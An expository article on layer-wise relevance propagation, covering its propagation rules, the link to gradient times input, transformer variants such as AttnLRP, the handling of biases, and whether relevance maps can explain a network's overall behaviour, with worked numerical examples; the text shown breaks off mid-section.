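# Whether layer-wise relevance attributions can explain the overall behaviour of deep networks

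## Relevance maps and the question of general behaviour

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input. The calculation starts from the network's output score and goes backwards, layer by layer, dividing the score among the parts of the network that contributed to it. The share that reaches a pixel or word is its relevance. Researchers based mostly in Berlin introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers, and much of the recent work applies it to language models. Each result concerns one input, but people who build or audit networks usually also want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried yet, and what would change if someone altered its parts. How far relevance results can help answer these questions is still an open question.

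### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, the units or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function g. The result is the unit's activation:

$$a_k = g\Big(b_k + \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

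Here a_j is the activation of unit j in the earlier layer, w_jk the weight on its connection to unit k, and b_k the bias of unit k. The function g is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The weights and biases are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

The last layer of a classifier gives a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. In a dense layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, which is standard in image classifiers, each unit receives input only from a small patch, and the same weights are used at every position, so the layer responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in the picture.

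Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. Successive blocks add their results to this list, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. The MLP blocks, made of dense layers, process each position separately. A final matrix converts the residual stream into a logit for every possible next token.

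### A map of an image and a map of a sentence

An attribution is a score of how much an input, or an internal part of a model, contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. They distinguish it from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure. They also argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the assumptions lie in the rule for dividing relevance at each layer.

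Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find out "separately for each image" which pixels counted for or against a classification, and by how much. They contrasted this with research into which stimulus a given neuron responds to most. Their main requirement was that relevance should sum to the same total in every layer, which many different rules can satisfy. The procedure needs no retraining, so they could apply it to networks that other people had built.

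One of the networks classified handwritten digits. For an image of a "3", the map for the class "3" assigns positive relevance to the middle horizontal stroke and to the empty space on the left, where an "8" would have ink. The map of the same image for the class "8" also assigns positive relevance to the middle stroke, but it assigns negative relevance to the empty space. Empty space can therefore be evidence, and a relevance map always applies to a particular output score for a particular input.

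Bach and colleagues checked such maps by flipping pixels between black and white in images of 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The score for the correct digit dropped sharply when they began with the most relevant pixels, but only slowly when they began with pixels of near-zero relevance. Flipping the most relevant blank pixels of a "3" led the network to classify it as an "8", as expected from the maps. So a map can help predict the network's output, at least for altered copies of the image it came from.

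For text, a relevance map assigns a number to each word. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) studies a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. The network sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In the sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", "worthy" has positive relevance for the class "very positive" and "difficult" has negative relevance.

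Maps of language models look much the same. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, with the instruction "You are not allowed to use any commas". The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers divided up the difference between the logit for the comma and the logit for "and", an acceptable continuation. The word "commas" clearly counted against writing a comma in the map of the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the small model's map.

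### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A single relevance map supports a claim about how much each pixel or word in one input contributed to a particular score. A summary of many maps supports a claim about which features tend to matter in a dataset. A general account of the network has to predict what it does with new inputs and after changes to its parts.

The usual vocabulary does not distinguish these, because authors tend to use "global" for anything that goes beyond one input. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes global explainability, in a single sentence, as both a general understanding of the model's overall logic and a description of how features influence predictions across the dataset. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) is stricter, defining a local explanation as a simple model that approximates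 the network within a set distance of one input, and a global explanation as one that does so over the whole region of inputs where people intend to use the network. By that standard, a relevance map is not yet either kind of explanation, because its list of shares does not give an output for any other input until someone adds a rule for reading it.

It is natural to infer a model's general behaviour from relevance maps of individual images, and researchers began doing so early. In maps from an older type of image classifier, Bach and colleagues noticed that the tails of aeroplanes received negative relevance "consistently" and that blue sky seemed to support the classification. A neural network's map of a tabby cat put relevance on the fur and also on the road beneath it, which had a similar colour and texture. This makes it plausible that the network detects cats largely by texture, but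 testing that would require showing it images of shaved cats and of roads that look like fur.

Such a guess can be wrong, as a film-review sentence in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) shows. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us". According to the map, it had not taken "never" into account, and the researchers supposed that the strong sentiment of "fails" had drowned the word out. The network did classify "never engages us" as negative, so someone with only the first map might wrongly conclude that it always ignores "never". But it rated "never a must-see film" as very positive, just like "a must-see film", although it treated "neither" in the same place as a negation. A reader could not have inferred the other maps from any one of them.

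Summaries help with this, but they also lose information. In the 2017 study, Arras and colleagues computed maps for all 2,210 test sentences and ranked the words by relevance for "very positive". The top ten included "funnier", "gorgeous" and "excellent", but also "wall" and "screen". The bottom ten included the contraction "n't". The ranked list doesn't show that the role of negation depended on what came next. In the individual maps for the class "very negative", negation had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "funny".

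Relevance maps can also be summarised by word combination. In 2019 Arras and colleagues averaged the maps of 213 two-word phrases like "not good", all of which the network classed as negative. For that class, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good", scored for the class "very positive", the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the positive word 4.5. These averages come closer to describing how the network composes meaning. But because the 213 negated phrases were all classed as negative, the averages leave out cases where negation didn't work, such as "never a must-see film".

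The same difficulty arises with language models. Tan and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 on instruction-following prompts that the smallest had got wrong. On average, the words of the instruction did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model, but clearly did in the larger ones. The researchers took this as evidence that scaling brings genuine improvement, but the support for this general claim about the models is weaker than it looks. Only about a fifth of the 265 failures yielded a pair of tokens clean enough to analyse. Relevance also divides up the difference between the wrong and the right token's logits, so when a larger model shifts that difference towards the right token, total relevance will tend to shift with it, although the version of LRP in this study preserves the total only approximately. The maps add information about where in the prompt the shift occurs.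 They often added little for mathematics problems, where a substantial fraction of the failures remained unexplained even after the researchers had traced relevance through the hidden layers.

### What a general account has to do

A general account should, to begin with, help someone predict outputs they have not seen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. An observer (in their study, another language model) sees a model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a related one, first without an explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Dividing it by the largest gain possible gives a normalised score:

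$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the observer is right 80% of the time unaided and 85% with the explanation, the gain is 5 points and the normalised score is 0.25. Subtracting the unaided score is important because a sensible observer can often guess what a model will do from the question alone. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that models wrote in words and found scores between 0.11 and 0.37, but the measure can be applied to explanations in any form. Their related questions differed from the original in at most two features, whereas an account of general behaviour has to work across much larger differences.

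An explanation of a network's general behaviour should also name the features the network uses and state how they combine. Complete access to the network's numbers is not enough for this. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which are all there to read, though someone still has to work out what each value stands for. In the paper's example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, certain units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Fine texture excites such a unit in some contexts and inhibits it in others. When the weights are multiplied through two layers, these effects cancel, and fine texture appears to have no influence. An account that only adds up contributions can therefore miss the features that matter most in combination.

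Finally, the account should correctly predict the effects of intervening on the network. If it attributes a behaviour to a hidden unit, then removing that unit, or replacing its activation with the value from another input, should change the output as predicted. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that published apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, but with contradictory mechanisms. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), distinguishes behavioural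 faithfulness, where the explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal steps.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) seeks a functional understanding of a model's behaviour and does not try to elucidate its inner workings. It is therefore fair to object that LRP's developers never promised an account of interventions. But a functional understanding would consist of predicting behaviour, so LRP can still be tested on that. LRP has also always been meant for more than explaining single decisions. The 2015 paper already proposed using heatmaps to validate trained models, and Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute of several of its authors, presents LRP as a basis for inspecting explanations at large scale and finding undesirable behaviour.

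Several kinds of evidence bear on whether LRP can meet these demands, each with different limits. A mathematical proof covers every network that satisfies its assumptions, but may reveal little about how a typical trained network behaves. In a controlled test, the experimenters know the right answer because they built the task around it, but they must judge whether the result carries over to a large model trained on ordinary data. Experiments with people measure prediction directly, although a poor result may be due to the display or the participants rather than the relevance values. Surveys of whole datasets can uncover unexpected patterns in a network's behaviour, but only for the sort of input the dataset contains, and they don't alter the network. Interventions give the best evidence about causes, but usually for one behaviour and a limited set of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic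 Interpretability* (2025) still lists as unsolved how to build enough networks with known correct explanations, how to design stress tests that reliably expose illusory explanations, and how to ensure that an understanding of a network's internals holds for inputs unlike those it came from.

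## How relevance is passed back through a network

Computing a relevance map takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass follows a propagation rule, and researchers have proposed many such rules for different kinds of layer. The choice of rule matters for explaining the network's overall behaviour because it determines which of the network's properties can appear in a map.

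### From the logit to the inputs

In the forward pass, the network processes the input while the software stores the activation of every unit. The user then selects an output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class, and its value becomes the relevance of the output unit. If the network has made a mistake, starting from the logit of the correct class may be more useful, as Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

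Now suppose that a unit k has relevance R_k. In the forward pass, each unit j in the layer below contributed the amount a_j w_jk to the sum that k computed. Bach and colleagues divide R_k in proportion to these contributions. The share that goes from k to j is a "message":

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The index h runs over all the units that feed into k. Since j normally feeds into several units, it receives several messages, and its relevance is their sum:

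$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The same two steps then apply to the next layer down, and so on until the relevance reaches the pixels or tokens.

If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, the messages to those inputs are also 3, 2 and −1. If the unit had counted against the class, with a relevance of −4, the messages would be −3, −2 and 1. The third input would receive positive relevance because it reduced the activation of a unit that lowered the class score.

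The messages from each unit add up to that unit's relevance, so the total is the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Each neuron passes back as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. Calculating relevance requires only the weights and stored activations, so it also works for activation functions that have no derivative. It takes about as long as one backward pass in training, and according to Samek and colleagues, a graphics processor can compute hundreds of relevance maps per second.

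### Conservation leaves the rule open

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints such as conservation, not by this particular formula, and they showed that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Their counterexample is a classifier that adds up one term c_d for each feature d, plus a bias b. The following rule conserves relevance perfectly:

$$R_d = f(x)\,\frac{|c_d|}{\sum_{d'} |c_{d'}|}$$

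With two terms of 5 and −2 and no bias, the score is 3, and the rule assigns the features relevances of about 2.14 and 0.86. The second feature gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score, because the rule gives every feature's relevance the same sign as the output. Bach and colleagues prefer R_d = c_d + b/V, where V is the number of features. This gives relevances of 5 and −2, which also add up to 3.

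The rejected form still appears in the literature. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) suggests dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size wherever a network adds two numbers. If the numbers are 5 and −2, both get relevance of the same sign, as in the counterexample. A conservation check would not detect this problem. The check can reveal an error in the software, but passing it is weak evidence that the relevance went to the right places.

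Bach and colleagues mention another possible constraint. If a unit's relevance and the sum of its inputs are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should not receive less relevance than one with a smaller contribution. This still doesn't determine how much relevance each input receives.

### Rules for different layers

The basic rule (LRP-0) applies the message formula unchanged. This can produce very large messages when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the messages are 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) blame such small denominators for poor maps of a network with three dense layers, which they had trained on handwritten digits against uneven grey backgrounds. Although the network classified 91% of the validation images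 correctly, they judged by eye that the pixels the basic rule ranked highest were not very relevant. However, a network trained on such images might really use the background.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep it away from zero. With z_k for the sum of the contributions to k, it reads:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

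The sign function is needed because adding a positive ε to a negative sum would bring it closer to zero. The extra term absorbs some relevance, especially at units with weak or contradictory inputs, so the epsilon rule breaks conservation by design. A very small ε only prevents numerical errors, while a larger one also changes the map. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 at every layer for a smoother distribution.

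The alpha-beta rule treats contributions that excite a unit separately from those that inhibit it. The superscripts + and − stand for the positive and negative parts:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^-}\right) R_k$$

Relevance is conserved if α − β = 1. (Some papers give β the opposite sign and write α + β = 1.) The value of β controls how much negative relevance appears. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, but α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

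With α = 1 and β = 0 the inhibiting part disappears, which leaves the positive rule (z+). It produces smooth maps without negative relevance for a positive output, although its results converge when it is applied through many layers, as the next section explains. The gamma rule, which comes from the overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), is a compromise. It strengthens positive weights by a factor that depends on γ:

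$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+)}\,R_k$$

The gamma rule is the same as the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive rule as γ grows. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists it among the rules that conserve relevance.

The rules give quite different results for the unit from the earlier example, which had a relevance of 4 and inputs that contributed 3, 2 and −1 (figures rounded):

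| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.4) | 2.73 | 1.82 | −0.91 | 3.64 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 |
| Positive | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 2.67 | 1.78 | −0.44 | 4 |

Under the alpha-beta rule, the weakest input has a relevance of −4 because it is the only inhibiting input and so gets the entire negative share. It would get the same −4 if it had contributed −0.01. The size of an input's negative relevance under this rule is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly it inhibited the unit.

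The first layer often needs a rule of its own. Under the basic rule, a black pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing and can't have any relevance, even if the network depends on that part of the picture being dark. For pixels whose values lie between a lowest value l_i and a highest value h_i, the z^B rule divides relevance in proportion to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

A black pixel (x_i = l_i = 0) with a negative weight gives a positive number, so dark areas can count as evidence.

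Most work on image classifiers now uses a composite rule, which applies different rules to different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions such as the very top layers, the epsilon rule for the dense layers near the output, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for convolutional layers. They favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers because the positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to separate there, so it is more practical to assign relevance to a group of neighbouring pixels. Sarpong and Commey describe maps from composite rules as empirically more faithful to the model's behaviour than maps from any single rule.

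Montavon and colleagues advise users who are unhappy with their heatmaps to try more propagation rules and pick the best one by pixel-flipping, the test that Bach and colleagues ran on handwritten digits. A good pixel-flipping result for the chosen rule is then partly due to the selection. Anyone comparing heatmaps of two networks also has to make sure that the same rules produced both.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

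In a network of ReLU units, the basic rule is equivalent to a much simpler method called gradient times input. This method multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly.

To see the equivalence, assume for now that there are no biases. The claim is that every unit has the relevance

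$$R_k = a_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

This holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that it holds for one layer. Units in that layer with zero activation then have zero relevance and send no messages. For an active unit, the activation a_k equals the sum in the denominator of the message formula, so the two cancel:

$$R_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\; a_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

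The last step follows from the chain rule, because a ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The claim therefore holds for the layer below and, by repeating the argument, for the inputs. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved this for piecewise linear activation functions, even in networks with biases, provided that the denominator includes the bias.

LRP and the input times the gradient differ for activation functions other than ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP with the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the slope of its activation function. The ratio and the slope are both 1 for an active ReLU. A saturated unit, whose output hardly changes with its input, has a slope near zero but can have a substantial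 ratio, so LRP can assign relevance where the ordinary gradient is close to zero.

The equivalence limits what a map from the basic rule can show about general behaviour. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each one. The gradient describes only the region that contains the current input. Two networks that compute the same function in that region therefore produce identical maps for that input, however much they differ elsewhere.

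Maps of deep networks from the basic rule tend to look noisy because the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. The gamma and positive rules reduce this noise by departing from the gradient. Their maps are easier to read but no longer describe exactly how the network responds to small changes in the input.

### Deriving rules from Taylor expansions

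Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules above from a common principle. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus one term for each input, which is the input's difference from its reference value times the function's slope with respect to that input. If the function is zero at the reference point (a root), only the input terms remain, and these can serve as relevance.

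A single Taylor expansion of a whole deep network works badly because the network has many roots, few of them meaningful, and its gradients are noisy. Some functions also can't be usefully split into a separate term for each input. Samek and colleagues give the example of x·y, whose two inputs matter only jointly near the origin.

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It assumes that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a positive constant, R_k = a_k c_k. Relevance is then a simple ReLU function of the activations in the layer below, and a root is easy to find. Montavon and colleagues leave the inhibiting inputs as they are and shrink all exciting inputs by the same fraction t until the unit's sum reaches zero. The required fraction is

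$$t = \frac{a_k}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}$$

Each exciting input has moved by t·a_j, and the slope is w_jk c_k. Multiplying these gives the message:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = t\,a_j w_{jk}^+ c_k = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}\,R_k$$

This is the positive rule. In the example with contributions of 3, 2 and −1, the total is 4 and the positive contributions sum to 5, so t is 4/5, or 0.8. Reducing each positive contribution by that fraction leaves 0.6 and 0.4, which cancel the −1. The derivation requires biases of zero or below, because with a positive bias the inputs might have to shrink past zero.

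Other reference points lead to other rules. Shrinking all activations together to a small fraction of their values gives the epsilon rule and, in the limit where the reference point is zero, the basic rule. Samek and colleagues argue that the basic rule is noisy because its reference point is far from the actual data. The gamma rule also has a reference point of this kind, but the alpha-beta rule does not, except in the special case of the positive rule.

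Relevance can be passed to the next layer only if the factor c_j is again roughly constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is, because it depends on a_j only indirectly, through two nested sums. This is an approximation, not a proof, and critics have challenged it (see the section on theoretical limits).

### Where the share of the biases goes

A bias contributes to a unit's sum but does not come from any input. The message formula at the start of this section leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive all of the relevance, including whatever was due to the bias. Samek and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, so the bias receives a share of the relevance and the relevance of the inputs no longer adds up to the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the sum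 matches the logit exactly only if all biases are zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to test the software.

Leaving out the bias can badly distort a map. Suppose a unit's inputs contribute 0.01 in total and its bias contributes 10. The unit is active almost entirely because of the bias, but the message formula assigns all its relevance to the inputs. Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, proposes treating the biases as inputs. For each bias, the network gets an additional input with the constant value 1, which passes through the layers unchanged until it reaches the bias's unit and is multiplied by the bias. The modified network has no biases but computes the same function. Its map shows the relevance of each pixel and, in a separate list, of each bias. If the biases shared a single constant input, the map would show only their total relevance.

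Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also treat the relevance of a bias as preserved, since the bias can be seen as an extra hidden unit with activation 1. They mention spreading its share equally over the inputs or excluding it as alternatives. *Bias Also Matters* works backwards from the output and attributes each layer's bias to that layer's input nodes. Combined with the gradient, these attributions recover the complete linear function that the network computes around a given input.

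Hobson's list seems the most useful of these treatments for understanding a network, because it shows how much of an output depends on the input at all. The other treatments either hide this amount or mix it with the relevance of the inputs.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain operations that are not sums of inputs with fixed weights. In attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others to get scores, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products to get the result at that position. A token can therefore affect the result through its value or by changing the weights.

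Transformers also normalise the list of numbers at each token position. LayerNorm, for instance, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in both operations. In attention, an additional term appears when the scores and the token representations vary together, which is likely because the network computes one from the other. In LayerNorm, the fraction of relevance that survives is

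$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where ε is a small constant in the layer itself. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of one millionth, almost nothing survives. This makes sense, because doubling all the numbers hardly changes the normalised result, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in LayerNorm as constants. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values, and LayerNorm becomes linear, so the standard rule for linear layers works for both. In practice, this only requires blocking gradients through these constants and then calculating gradient times input.

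The drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance in attention. If a word mattered only because it directed attention to another word, it gets no relevance by that route. The map can show which tokens supplied the information but not why the network attended to them, which a general account would also have to explain.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, does follow the weights back to the queries and keys. Its rules are the following:

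- **Half rule:** when the network multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the relevance. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither deserves more credit than the other. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result, gives the same answer when zero is the baseline.
- **Softmax rule:** the relevance of score x_i is x_i(R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j), where s_i is the resulting attention weight and R_i is the relevance of that weight. This equals gradient times input for the softmax. It doesn't conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all scores are zero, as if it had a built-in bias.
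- **Identity rule:** relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, because the function has only one input and one output. It also passes unchanged through the division in a normalisation layer, as it does when the normaliser is constant.

For linear layers AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where the maps are noisier. In an attention operation, the half rule and the epsilon rule combine. With A_ji for the attention weights, V_ip for the values and O_jp for the results, the relevance of a weight is

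$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

Adding the same number to every score does not change the attention weights or the total relevance, but it changes how the softmax rule divides that relevance among the scores, because each score x_i appears as a factor in the formula. The division can therefore depend on a quantity that has no effect on the network's output.

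Both versions are in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) groups methods by whether they follow only the values, like the rules of Ali and colleagues, or also the queries and keys. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules for models that process both images and text. For Aurora, a transformer that forecasts weather, *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) combines the epsilon rule with the identity rule at LayerNorm. Where a connection skips some layers and rejoins the main path, the paper divides relevance equally between the two branches. This conserves the total, but a branch that contributed only a tenth of the sum still receives half the relevance.

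Early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks at all, according to Arras and colleagues. In 2025 they proved that all the transformer rules, including those of AttnLRP, can be computed as gradient times input on a network whose layers are modified to change the gradients but not the outputs. This made AttnLRP between 1.5 and 2 times faster in their tests. Lee and Millan Arias define rules for 47 elementary operations, which software can combine into a procedure for new architectures. This makes LRP easier to apply, but someone still has to decide how each operation should divide relevance.

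### One map and two functions

A small example shows how much of a function such a map can reveal. Consider two networks with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\mathrm{OR} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 if at least one of them is.

At the input (1, 1), both networks output 1. In the AND network, each input contributes 1 to the single hidden unit. The message formula ignores the bias of −1 and divides the relevance of 1 into (0.5, 0.5). In the OR network, the hidden units have activations of 2 and 1, and the output subtracts the second from the first, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The first unit passes back 1 to each input and the second passes back −0.5 to each, so the input relevances are again (0.5, 0.5).

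The two functions have the same map under the basic rule, and they would under any other rule that treats the inputs alike and passes the full output of 1 back to them. Both functions are symmetric in their inputs, so such a rule has to give each input half. The average of the two inputs would also have this map.

Counting the biases makes the maps for AND and OR differ. AND has relevance of (1, 1) for the inputs and −1 for the bias, whereas OR has (0, 0) for the inputs and 1 for the bias of its second hidden unit. This reflects a real difference between the networks, because at (1, 1) a small decrease in one input lowers the output of AND but leaves that of OR unchanged. But someone who saw only the zeros for OR might conclude that the network ignores its inputs.

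A second map from the message formula, taken at the input (1, 0), also helps. AND outputs 0, so it has no relevance to distribute. OR outputs 1 and all of its relevance goes to the first input, so its map is (1, 0). The average would give (0.5, 0). Several maps therefore begin to identify the function when one could not, although here the outputs alone (0, 1 and 0.5) are enough to tell the three apart.

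Different functions can have the same maps for every one of these inputs. Montavon and colleagues describe a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. With the message formula, its maps are the same as those of OR at all four combinations of 0 and 1, but at (0.5, 0.5) OR outputs 1 and this network outputs 0.5.

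## Why relevance is hard to read through dense layers

The networks in the last example had so few units that a reader could follow every message by hand. Image classifiers often end in dense layers with hundreds or thousands of units, and relevance has to pass through all of these layers before it reaches a pixel. Relevance is hard to read in these layers because it spreads over very many units, the units have no position in the image, and the propagation rules either blur or amplify the differences between them.

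### Spread and missing positions

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, used a small classifier with four convolutional layers and two dense ones. Each unit in the last convolutional layer has 1,152 inputs, all from a 3-by-3 patch of positions. Each of the 1,024 units in the first dense layer has 8,192 inputs, which come from every part of the image. If half of these inputs were active and half of the active ones had positive weights, the positive rule would divide a dense unit's relevance among about 2,000 of them.

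The epsilon rule, which Samek and colleagues recommend for dense layers, limits the spread somewhat. With ε = 0.4, a unit whose input contributions sum to 0.1 passes on 20% of its relevance, and the ε term absorbs the rest.

Dense units also lack a position in the image. A convolutional unit corresponds to a particular place, so software can show its relevance there. A dense unit receives input from the whole image, so a researcher can only report its relevance as a number or pass it further down to the pixels. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what each unit responds to, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

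Passing the relevance down to the pixels may not help either. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tried this with VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers. They chose a picture full of animals, which the network classified as a toyshop, and computed a relevance map for each of eight active units in the first dense layer. The maps were almost identical, although further tests suggested that the units responded to different animals.

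Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, give another example of how much position matters. The flat rule gives every input of a unit the same share of relevance. In a convolutional layer this produces a coarse but usable map, because each unit covers only a patch of the image. In a dense layer it would give every part of the image the same relevance, so they consider it unsuitable there. The flat rule also assigns relevance to inputs that a unit ignores. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that, under certain rules, a feature with no effect on the output can still have non-zero relevance.

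### Blurring and amplification

Spreading would do little harm if each dense unit distributed its relevance in its own distinct pattern. But the patterns themselves change as relevance passes through successive layers, and a network with two units per layer is enough to show how. Suppose that relevance passes down through each layer according to this matrix, whose columns show how each upper unit divides its relevance:

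$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each layer has two units, and the contributions to each unit are in a ratio of 3 to 2, with the larger coming from the unit in the same position in the layer below. The positive rule then passes 60% of a unit's relevance to that unit and 40% to the other. If the explanation of one class starts with relevance (1, 0), it becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), and after three layers (0.504, 0.496). The explanation of another class, starting with (0, 1), ends up as (0.496, 0.504). The two would look the same on a heatmap, so the user's choice of class hardly affects the explanation they see.

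Under the basic rule, the shares can be negative. If one input contributes 2 to a unit and the other −1, and the other way round for the second unit, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Now (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), then (5, −4), and after three layers (14, −13). The total is still 1, as conservation requires, but each part is more than ten times the size of the score it should explain. The other class gives (−13, 14), so the result depends on the choice of class. It is also sensitive to small disturbances. A start of (0.50, 0.50) stays the same through all three layers, but (0.51, 0.49) becomes (0.77, 0.23).

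Both matrices have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}p & 1-p\\ 1-p & p\end{pmatrix}$$
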